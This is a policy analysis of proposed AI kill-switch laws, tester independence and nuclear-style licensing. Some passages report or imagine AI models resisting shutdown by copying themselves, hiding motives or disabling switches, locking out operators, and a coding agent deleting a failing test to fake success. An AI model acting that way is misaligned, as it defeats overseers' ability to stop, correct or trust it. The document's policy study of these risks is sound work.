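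Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of the Commons debate of 16 June, contains the full text of a clause on shutdown powers. The clause would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, power to shut down a data centre or an AI system that it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report the reasons to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown.

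Data centre operators would have to install whatever equipment they needed to comply, and the minister would need a secure way to reach them. Operators would also have to hold "regular emergency exercises" to check that they could receive a direction safely and carry it out. This comes closer to an end-to-end drill than anything in the US bills, because it tests communication as well as the shutdown itself. But the clause doesn't specify how often to hold the exercises, what counts as a pass, or who judges the results.

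If officials intervened directly, for example by closing a building, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. The clause doesn't offer compensation to the operator's customers. Because the clause focuses on data centres, a minister could shut down a British data centre that hosts many harmless services while a dangerous model on American servers continued to answer British users.

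Even if the clause became law, it would only permit ministers to create these powers. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* later moved to the House of Lords, where members tabled their own amendments.

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a California report from November 2026, proposes a state-level emergency order, licensed testers, and a requirement that developers show they can shut a system down. These proposals would need legislation to take effect. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that if Congress doesn't act, states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

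The FRONTIER Act would partly close that opening. It would override new state requirements for AI developers on transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting. Jay Obernolte's office says this would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Shutdown orders aren't among those requirements, and the clause that makes the federal procedure exclusive binds only federal officials. California's emergency order might therefore survive even if the state's rules for testers didn't. The order could affect people outside California, because a developer that couldn't reliably separate Californian users from others might turn the model off for everyone.

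| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Test or exercise before an emergency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | None required | Introduced in July 2026, not law |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | None in Kennedy's reported description | Blocked on 16 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | No shutdown test, but a yearly audit of large developers' safety frameworks | Introduced in July 2026, not law |
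| California report | The state | A demonstration by the developer | Recommendation, November 2026 |
| UK new clause 12 | Secretary of State | Regular emergency exercises | Debated in June 2026, after which the Bill went to the Lords |

In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry listed the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

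### What a mistaken order would cost

Rand Paul objected to Kennedy's bill partly because AI will spread through the whole economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, most wouldn't, because their software would fall below the thresholds for computing power and revenue. But if the software ran on a frontier model, an order to stop the model would stop the software too. Paul's example is therefore a better argument about the effects of a shutdown than about the cost of building the switch.

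The AI Kill Switch Act's sponsors point to its graduated response, under which the government could have the developer slow the system or suspend one group of users instead of starting with a full shutdown. This would help if officials understood the fault well enough to choose a limited measure. The Act requires CISA to consider critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but doesn't expressly require the secretary to do so before issuing an order. The word "proportionate" may cover this, but a duty to check for a working fallback would be clearer.

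Neither House bill's emergency procedure offers compensation for a mistaken order. A company that earned $500 million a year from a model would lose about $62 million in sales during a 45-day suspension. A hospital or bank that depended on the model would also have losses, and neither procedure gives customers a right to petition or request a hearing. Compensation would spread these losses more fairly, but the prospect of a large payout might make officials hesitate in a real emergency.

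Some of the harm from a shutdown would fall on people abroad. In the Commons debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked how ministers would protect public services from decisions by foreign companies and governments. She cited the US decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. A British hospital couldn't use either American appeal procedure, and its own government couldn't reverse the order.

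### Political misuse and vague triggers

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*) that a mandated kill switch over information technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if officials abused it. He also sees a conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The article describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because government control over the internet could threaten speech.

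One clause of the AI Kill Switch Act gives this objection some force. It would require companies to be able to suspend users whom the secretary identified as a risk, even if the risk was only a breach of the company's terms of service. The secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident, but a government might then be tempted to include journalists or political opponents who had little to do with the incident.

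Lieu replies that the government needs "clear authority and process". The June episode supports him to some extent, since officials without a kill switch law used export controls. Without such a law, the government can still stop a model, and may do so with fewer safeguards. But the AI Kill Switch Act would add a new power without limiting the existing one. The FRONTIER Act answers Thierer better, because it would require written reasons, set time limits and restrict other ways to reach the same result.

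Legal limits are only useful if the conditions for an order are clear. Klaassen and Frazier say lawmakers have left unclear, among other points, when a shutdown is justified. Read literally, the term "loss-of-control scenario" could include a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished, because the developer didn't intend that goal. It could also include an agent that takes over a power station's controls. The proportionality requirement should prevent a full shutdown over the deleted test, but the secretary would make that judgement first and a court might review it weeks later.

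CISA couldn't easily fix this by regulation. The bill requires it to update the definitions of the companies and technology covered, but not the definition of an incident. Congress could add a threshold for harm to every category, although a high threshold would prevent action against a model that had escaped control but not yet hurt anyone. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by allowing orders based on predicted harm. However, officials would have to judge whether a disaster was imminent, and there are few agreed methods for doing so.

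Paul suggested that a bipartisan committee first study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action. A study could help with the technical work of defining an emergency, but Congress doesn't need to wait for a study before requiring companies to test the switches they already have.

### Attackers and false reassurance

*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, describes an imagined rogue AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. The article treats a mandated switch as a danger in itself. An attacker who gained control of a switch could disable every service that relied on the model, or threaten to do so for ransom.

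In the June debate, British MPs raised the same fear about other technology. One said that Norway and Denmark had imported hundreds of buses from China with kill switches that could have disabled entire public transport networks. A foreign company held the switches, and the cities hadn't known about them.

AI developers can already turn off their own services, so a legal duty to keep that ability doesn't necessarily create a new target for attackers. The risk depends on how the government's order reaches the developer. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary would give the order to the company, and the company's staff would operate the switch. A direct government connection to the servers would be much more dangerous, because an attacker with one stolen government password could shut down several companies' models. Even a secure message can be forged, so exercises like those in the British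 clause should include a false order that staff are supposed to reject.

A kill switch could also fail on the systems people most want it for. After Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Semafor pointed out that models can resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that people had already caught models trying all three. The bill treats some of this behaviour as grounds for an order, but an order doesn't give the company a better way to stop the model.

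Government orders may also come too late. Thierer thinks it very unlikely that officials could use the bill to stop an intrusion immediately. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, while the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident. In a fast attack, the company's own decision will matter more than the secretary's. An order would be more useful if a company refused to act or if a problem continued for weeks.

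Thierer expects that a mandate would produce "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. He also warns that it could put American developers at a disadvantage, since US law doesn't govern Chinese systems. He compares it to the years of approvals that held back commercial drones in the United States. The drone comparison is weak for a kill switch alone, because none of these bills' shutdown provisions makes a developer wait for permission to release a model, but it would apply better to licensing.

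Supporters of the bill predict the opposite about competition. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said in the sponsors' announcement that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI pointed out that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. A legal minimum would improve on that, but without a required test, a company could wrongly report for years that it had a kill switch.

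## Who carries out independent tests

A company that tests its own kill switch also decides what counts as a pass and whether to disclose a failure. Knight Capital reviewed its own trading controls and missed the weaknesses that cost it more than $460 million. An outside tester might have found them, but only if it had been free to choose what to examine and to report its findings. Most of the organisations that test AI models today depend on developers for access, money or future work.

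### Five questions about independence

"Independent" often means only that the tester and the developer are separate organisations. The answers to five questions are more informative:

- Who chooses the tester? A developer that makes the choice can pick a lenient tester and drop a strict one.
- Who pays? A tester that lives on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy. Free use of an expensive model can have the same effect.
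- What access does the tester get? It may see only the public product, or also the model without its safeguards, internal records, staff, and the machines that run the model.
- Who sees the results? The tester may report to the developer alone, or also to a regulator or the public.
- Does a bad result have consequences? It may block a release, lead to a fine or change nothing.

A testing arrangement can do well on one question and badly on another. A government institute that charges nothing may see only what the developer chooses to show it, and an auditor with full access may write a frank report that nobody outside the company reads. The answers also affect each other. The more a developer can lose from a bad result, the more reason it has to pressure the tester, so the rules on who chooses and pays the tester matter most when a test decides whether a product may be sold.

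### Testing a system and auditing a company

A tester gives a model tasks, or sets off an alarm, and records what happens. An auditor reads the company's procedures and records, interviews staff, and checks whether the company did what the law or its own policy requires. For a kill switch, a tester would start a drill and time it, while an auditor might check whether the company has a shutdown plan, held the drills it promised and fixed the faults they exposed.

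A company can pass an audit by faithfully following a bad safety plan. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes a similar point about a proposal for federal rules that OpenAI published in June. The proposal includes a yearly outside audit, but the auditor would check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified.

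A test shows how the system performed on one day, while an audit may reveal why it will fail later. At the Salem nuclear plant, the master list of equipment omitted the trip breakers. An auditor who checked the breakers against the list could have noticed the omission and asked who maintained them. A kill switch needs both a test and an audit, and a law that requires only an audit may leave the switch untested.

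### Voluntary arrangements

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test leading models by agreement with their developers. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, measures what models can do on their own and sometimes investigates incidents.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. AP reported that the accord leaves the companies to police themselves.

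| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Who sees the results | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes | The institute, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | Models, sometimes before release | Developer and government, and the public in part | None by law |
| METR | METR and the developer, by agreement | METR's funders, with free credits from developers | Models, and records in some cases | Depends on the agreement | None by law |
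| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the developer | Unclear | Potentially broad | Unclear | None by law |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Unclear | Unclear | None by law |

The government institutes have the best payment arrangements, but developers take part voluntarily and can decide what to do with the results. In November 2024, for example, the two institutes published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about four weeks after it went on sale, although they had received the model before its release. The US institute found that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

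OpenAI's June plan would make CAISI testing mandatory before a release. But Khan points out that CAISI couldn't block the release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were too understaffed to meet its deadlines, developers could release models untested. CAISI would also develop some of its methods with the companies it measures.

A government tester can be independent of the companies but not of the government. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, restricted Anthropic's models in June, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend others. CAISI's staff might then have to test a model that their superiors had already declared dangerous or safe.

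METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free access and computing credits. In *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), Stan reports that METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Such a model might conceivably overlook or excuse a related model's behaviour. There is no evidence that this happened or that the gift influenced METR, but an investigator in this position can't easily buy the same help elsewhere.

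Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" because they want the labs to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. This is one person's remark and doesn't measure how much the pressure changes what auditors write, but it is credible because an evaluator gains little by admitting to such pressure. The developer's ability to decline the next test is enough to create this pressure, even if nobody threatens the tester.

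Embedded evaluators could see things that visitors miss, such as a drill that went badly or an alarm that staff dismissed. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June might have objected when staff let the suspicious test continue. But people who work beside a company's engineers for months may come to share their assumptions. Nuclear inspectors are also stationed at power plants, but the regulator employs them.

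Anthropic has itself proposed conditions that would make an evaluator more independent. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, reproduces part of a framework for regulation that the company published in June. Under that framework:

- Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer.
- They would see its unredacted risk report and test its most capable models.
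- They would publish a review that states where they disagree with the developer.
- They would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise publish their concerns, including concerns about how the developer treated them.

The framework also suggests government or pooled funding. If Anthropic's embedded evaluators worked on these terms, they would have more freedom than most outside testers have now. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, because no law requires it.

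The White House accord is modelled on financial auditing, in which a committee of the board, rather than the managers under examination, typically hires the auditor. This helps, though the board also has an interest in a favourable audit. Financial auditors work under detailed standards and can be sued or lose their licences for careless work. AI auditors have hardly any agreed standards, and a company that violated the accord would not be breaking the law.

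### State laws and the federal bill

California and Illinois passed laws on outside examination in 2026, and Congress has a bill on it. The table also includes the proposals that a panel of experts made to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in November.

| Law or proposal | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Who sees the results | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California law) | The developer, which need not hire anyone | The developer, but not according to the result | By agreement | By agreement | A court may consider the audit |
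| SB 315 (Illinois law) | The developer | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | State officials, with a public summary | Officials learn of breaches |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | The developer, from licensed assessors | The developer | Unredacted records and staff, in a June draft | Federal officials, in the draft | Referral for enforcement, in the draft |
| California panel | Possibly the state | Developers, through fees | Sufficient access to the models | State regulators, unredacted | Depends on future legislation |

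SB 813 became law on 9 September. According to the news site CalMatters (*SB 813*, 2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Developers may pay them reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The auditors must also reach their conclusions free of the developer's control. The agency must write procedures for suspending organisations, and the grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity.

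The law expressly makes hiring one of these organisations voluntary for developers. An early version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to hire one, because a certificate would have been a defence in lawsuits over harm the system caused. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit is only relevant evidence. This prevents a lenient certificate from shielding a careless company, but it also leaves developers with less to gain from a strict examination.

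Under SB 813, the organisations must report each year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods and on changes in their funding or governance. The reports don't have to include findings about particular systems, so a company could fail an examination without the state learning of it.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises its main provisions. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders from the registry. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they take part in its audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final version has a general rule against relationships that would impair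 an auditor's independence, but an auditor who hopes to work for the developer after the audit might not think it necessary to disclose this.

Both deadlines are far off by the standards of AI. In September, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In the order, he told agencies to speed up both laws, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

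Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. From 2028, SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor's report must include any material departure from the law, an assessment of internal controls, the methods used, and the conflicts of interest of everyone involved. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois among the three states that have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315.

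But the developer still picks the auditor, and the audit concerns compliance. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for AI. Business groups opposing AB 1405 in California called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of conduct and enough resources for complex work. They were largely right about the shortage, though they had an interest in delay.

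The federal FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license organisations to assess AI companies' practices and their response to risks, WLRN reports. The bill's sponsors proposed a similar scheme in a June discussion draft, with CAISI as the licensing body. CAISI would have set assessors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and could have revoked their licences. Large developers would have needed an assessment twice a year. Assessors would have judged whether a developer's safety framework was adequate as well as whether the developer followed it, which is more than SB 315 requires of auditors.

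Licensing assessors can keep out the incompetent and the dishonest, but it does less to stop a developer from hiring whichever licensed assessor seems easiest to satisfy. California's panel addressed both problems. According to CalMatters, it recommended that the state license verifiers, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning verifiers to AI companies instead of letting the companies hire their own auditors. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings.

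Legislators can't introduce bills based on the panel's recommendations until they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers. A proposal for assigned testers may be harder to pass. Legislators removed a compulsory yearly audit from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, before passing it.

### Evidence from an experiment in Gujarat

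The best field evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years on an experiment with 473 industrial plants.

Gujarat already required such plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers left this system in place for about half the plants, picked at random. For the other half they changed several things at once:

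- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent teams made back-checks, which means that they returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the back-checks.

The researchers also measured pollution at plants under the old system to check what auditors reported. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but 59% did. If every plant they reported really was over the limit, they passed about seven out of eight violators. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, as they would if auditors had invented numbers to pass plants.

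Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants where an outside party assigned and paid them. This suggests that most of them already knew how to measure pollution.

The plants' average emissions then fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much emissions varied between plants). The drop came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties, such as closure, for extreme cases.

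The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so its results can't be used to work out how much each contributed to the improvement. A government that adopted only one of them couldn't count on the same result. SB 813's ban on payment by result, for instance, is weaker than central payment. Gujarat's plants didn't need to offer auditors a contractual bonus for good results, because they could hire someone else the following year.

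### A market with few qualified testers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to share among them. The United States has roughly five frontier developers, by Khan's estimate, and few organisations can test their models for dangerous capabilities. If only three testers qualified, a developer would draw the same one twice in a row about a third of the time, and would probably work with all three within a few years. Random assignment would still prevent a developer from dismissing a critical tester, but both sides would know they were likely to work together again.

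Conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. If one of three testers had received a large gift from a developer and another employed that developer's former staff, the state would have only one left to assign. Licensing rules strict enough to guarantee independence could leave no eligible testers for the first few years, while loose rules would allow testers with conflicts to be licensed.

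Better incentives also can't give testers skills they lack. The auditors in Gujarat took an established measurement and compared it with a legal limit. Testers judging whether a model might escape human control have no such measurement or limit, so an honest tester could be wrong, and a dishonest one could be hard to catch. Pollution auditors can also take their own instruments to the chimney, while AI testers need the developer to give them access to its systems and may need its models to interpret the records.

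Central payment is the easiest arrangement to carry over to AI testing, because a state could charge every large developer a fee and pay testers from the fund even if there were few of them. The California panel already envisages a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors, although it would spend the money on CalCompute, a public computing service.

Back-checks can also be used for results that a second team can measure again, such as the time a company takes to stop a model. If a regulator repeats one drill in five, chosen at random, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of repeating at least one of five drills whose results a tester falsified. With only five developers and one official drill a year at each, a regulator could afford to repeat all five. It would have to repeat each drill soon afterwards, because the company might change its system, and a different result would then prove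 little about the tester.

The fall in pollution is the hardest result to transfer to AI. Plants cleaned up because accurate reports went to a regulator that could punish them. SB 813 doesn't link reports to such a regulator. In Illinois, officials will receive the audits, but the law doesn't require a good audit before release. More truthful reports might still embarrass a developer into acting, or help someone who sues it.

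Another way around the shortage, Khan suggests, is for the government to do the assessments itself. With so few developers, this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. The government would have to compete with developers for staff and get access to models, which it has no right to today. It could also combine the two approaches, with private testers doing most of the work and a public institute doing the back-checks.

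### Tests of the shutdown itself

There appears to be no public report of any of these bodies testing a developer's shutdown mechanism. Experiments on whether models resist being stopped don't test whether a company can find every copy of a model, cancel every credential and reach the right engineer outside working hours.

The July incident was outsiders' best opportunity so far to examine a real shutdown, but OpenAI's terms limited METR and Redwood Research to events before the shutdown began. The company's other advisers checked its account, which does not test whether the shutdown would work next time.

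Access probably explains much of this gap. An evaluator can measure a model's skill at hacking or biology through the same API that customers use. To test a shutdown, the evaluator would need the developer's internal records of running copies and permission to set off an alarm without warning the staff. Developers have reasons to hesitate, because a drill can disconnect customers and a detailed report on a weak switch would help an attacker. A tester could address the second concern by giving the full results to a regulator and publishing only whether the company passed.

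The shortage of testers should matter less for shutdown drills, because running one doesn't require knowing how a model might help build a weapon. Security companies and engineers who keep large cloud services running already rehearse failures, trace stolen credentials and time emergency responses, so a government could recruit from a much larger group than today's AI evaluators. But many of these companies also sell services to AI developers, so they would need the same checks for conflicts of interest.

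None of the enacted laws clearly requires such a test. Audits in Illinois or under the FRONTIER Act might cover shutdown drills if the developer's framework promised them. SB 813's criteria for verification organisations cover expertise in assessing risk but don't mention shutdown. The demonstration that California's panel wants from large developers is closer to such a test, and the Governor of California describes the shutdown protocols as "verified". But a demonstration can still be an easy test if the developer picks the day, the model and the staff on duty. It would resemble an unannounced drill only if the verifier made those choices.

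## How nuclear plants and aircraft are licensed

Most of the outside bodies that test AI models can report a bad result but can't prevent a release. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can refuse to let a company run a reactor, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep a new airliner on the ground. Both agencies attach conditions to their permission that last as long as the plant runs or the aircraft flies. Supporters of AI licensing cite these regimes for their safety records, while opponents cite their cost and delay.

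### Permission to build and permission to operate

The older route to a working US nuclear plant has two steps. The company first gets a construction permit and later an operating licence. According to Third Way, a think tank, 98% of the plants now operating took this route. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* sets out the stages:

1. The company submits a safety analysis report. It describes the design and the site, works through hypothetical accidents, and explains which features would prevent them or limit the damage.
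2. NRC staff examine the site's population, earthquakes and water, the plant's expected response to accidents, the company's technical qualifications and its emergency plans. They publish a safety evaluation.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, reviews the application and reports to the five commissioners.
4. The agency holds a public hearing, which the law requires before a construction permit.
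5. The company later submits a final safety analysis report on the finished design and its operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the committee review the plant again before the NRC issues an operating licence. This time there is a hearing only if someone whose interests the plant might affect asks for one.

The company takes a large financial risk between the two steps because it may finish a plant and never run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because state and local officials refused to take part in its emergency plan.

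In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence for construction and operation to make the process more predictable. The licence lists in advance the inspections, tests and analyses that the finished plant must undergo and the criteria it must meet. Before the plant starts up, the NRC verifies that it has met every criterion. Opponents can get a hearing at this stage only if they show that the plant has not met the criteria or will not meet them.

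A company can also settle some questions before it applies. The NRC can approve a site for 10 to 20 years before anyone chooses a reactor for it, and can certify a standard design for 15 years independently of any site. After certification, the NRC can change the design only if it broke the rules in force when it was certified or if public safety requires a change. This protects the company from shifting demands, but the company has to supply an essentially complete design at the start.

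### A limit, a test and a deadline

Each operating licence includes technical specifications, which are binding limits derived from the safety analysis. eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* distinguishes several types. A safety limit applies to an important measurement, such as cooling water pressure. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and can't restart it until the NRC agrees. A limiting condition for operation sets the minimum equipment that must work. If the plant falls below that minimum, the operator must shut down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit. A surveillance requirement is a test, calibration or inspection that shows whether the equipment still works.

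Emergency power is a good example. The pumps that cool a reactor need electricity even after the chain reaction stops, so a typical plant has two diesel generators in case it loses power from the grid. The NRC publishes a template for plants with Westinghouse reactors, NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2005). Its limiting condition is that both generators work, along with two separate connections to the grid. The agency has approved different times for some plants, but the template's main requirements are these:

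| Situation | What the operator must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators work | Start each one and run it under load | Every 31 days |
| One generator is out of service | Check the grid connections | Within 1 hour, then every 8 hours |
| | Show that the other generator doesn't have the same fault, or start it to check that it works | 24 hours |
| | Repair the generator | 72 hours |
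| Both are out of service | Repair at least one | 2 hours |
| The operator misses a repair deadline | Stop the reactor | 6 hours |
| | Cool it down fully | 36 hours |

The last two times are counted from the missed deadline. The 24-hour check is meant to detect a common-cause failure. The NRC explained the deadline in a 1980 letter to operators. The safety analysis assumes that the plant can survive the failure of any single component. This is no longer true when a backup is missing, so the deadline limits how long the plant can run in that state.

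Because of these rules, the people in the control room don't have to argue about whether a broken generator is serious enough to justify a shutdown, which could cost the company a lot of money. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts has a similar form. But OpenAI wrote the rule for itself and can change it, while a nuclear operator needs the NRC's approval to change a technical specification.

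### Inspectors and changes to the plant

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant site. They can enter the control room, read the records and watch tests without an appointment. The agency moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

Under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, an operator can change a nuclear plant without prior approval if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications and meets eight criteria. For example, it must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, or create the possibility of a type of accident that the safety analysis didn't consider. The operator does this assessment and keeps a written record for inspectors. If the change fails any of the criteria, the operator must apply for a licence amendment.

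The method depends on the operator asking the right questions. In 2010 and 2011 the owner of the San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators, mainly under section 50.59. These heat exchangers turn water into steam, and design differences in the new ones made their tubes vibrate and wear. A tube leaked in January 2012, and the owner permanently closed the plant in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed an opportunity to spot weaknesses in the owner's assessment.

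AI developers change their systems far more often, so a licence for a frontier model would need a similar rule about which updates require approval. The San Onofre case suggests that the rule would be hardest to apply to changes that look like ordinary replacements.

### Whether licensing stifled nuclear power

Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 for a combined licence to build two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and received it in February 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, so construction took about three times as long as the review. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent over $500 million developing its first design and applying for certification, though only part of that went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in fees.

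Recent reviews have been quicker. In March 2024, TerraPower filed a 14,000-page application for a reactor in Wyoming, and it received a construction permit two years later, according to Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process*. The technical review took less than 18 months, nine months faster than the NRC had estimated, according to POWER Magazine's *A Historic First*. *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority got a permit for a small reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review. The NRC (2026) has since issued a third permit for an advanced reactor.

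These times aren't directly comparable with Vogtle's four years, because Vogtle's licence also covered operation. TerraPower expects to finish building in early 2031 and must then supply a final safety analysis before it can run the plant.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". The order says that the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, and that only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. It blames the NRC for trying to guard against the most remote risks without enough regard for the cost, and for charging applicants by the hour. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the nuclear operator Constellation, told reporters that companies were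 "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

The count of two reactors is weaker evidence that slow licensing prevents construction than it looks. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors, but only the two at Vogtle are running. Utilities abandoned two others in South Carolina in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and never started the remaining ten. These projects were already licensed, so a faster decision would probably not have saved many of them. Cheap natural gas and high construction costs did more to stop them.

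But regulation can raise construction costs even when the licence comes on time. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, new requirements forced companies to redesign half-built plants. The figures also exclude companies that never applied because they expected a long and expensive review. Licensing probably made nuclear plants slower and more expensive to build, but it wasn't the only cause of the decline and may not have been the main one.

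Licensing delays would matter more for AI than for nuclear reactors. A reactor can run for 60 years, so a 14-month review is a small part of its life. Developers often replace a leading AI model in less than 14 months.

### The nuclear reforms of 2025 and 2026

The executive order required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an old one within a year, and it capped the agency's fees to enforce the deadlines. It also required the NRC to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Congress had created the NRC in the 1970s partly because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The order restores some of that double role, although the ADVANCE Act of 2024 had already required the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

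In March 2026 the NRC approved a third licensing route, Part 53, which companies may use instead of the older two. Applicants propose their own measures of risk and rely more on probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how often chains of failures would lead to an accident (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). According to the eCFR, Part 53 keeps the limiting conditions, the surveillance tests and the duty to shut down a plant that doesn't meet a condition. Utility Dive reported that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had complained that an early version didn't require new reactors to be safer than old ones, while the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research centre, thought the draft was too long.

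A much larger proposal, at 553 pages, followed in July (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). NRC officials claimed it could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for final rules, but the NRC doesn't appear to have issued a final version of this proposal.

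The NRC has finished some narrower changes. In October it issued a rule that lets applicants reuse evidence from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has authorised and tested. Critics told the agency that those departments accept different levels of risk and may keep their data secret. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the NRC replied it would still review each application independently.

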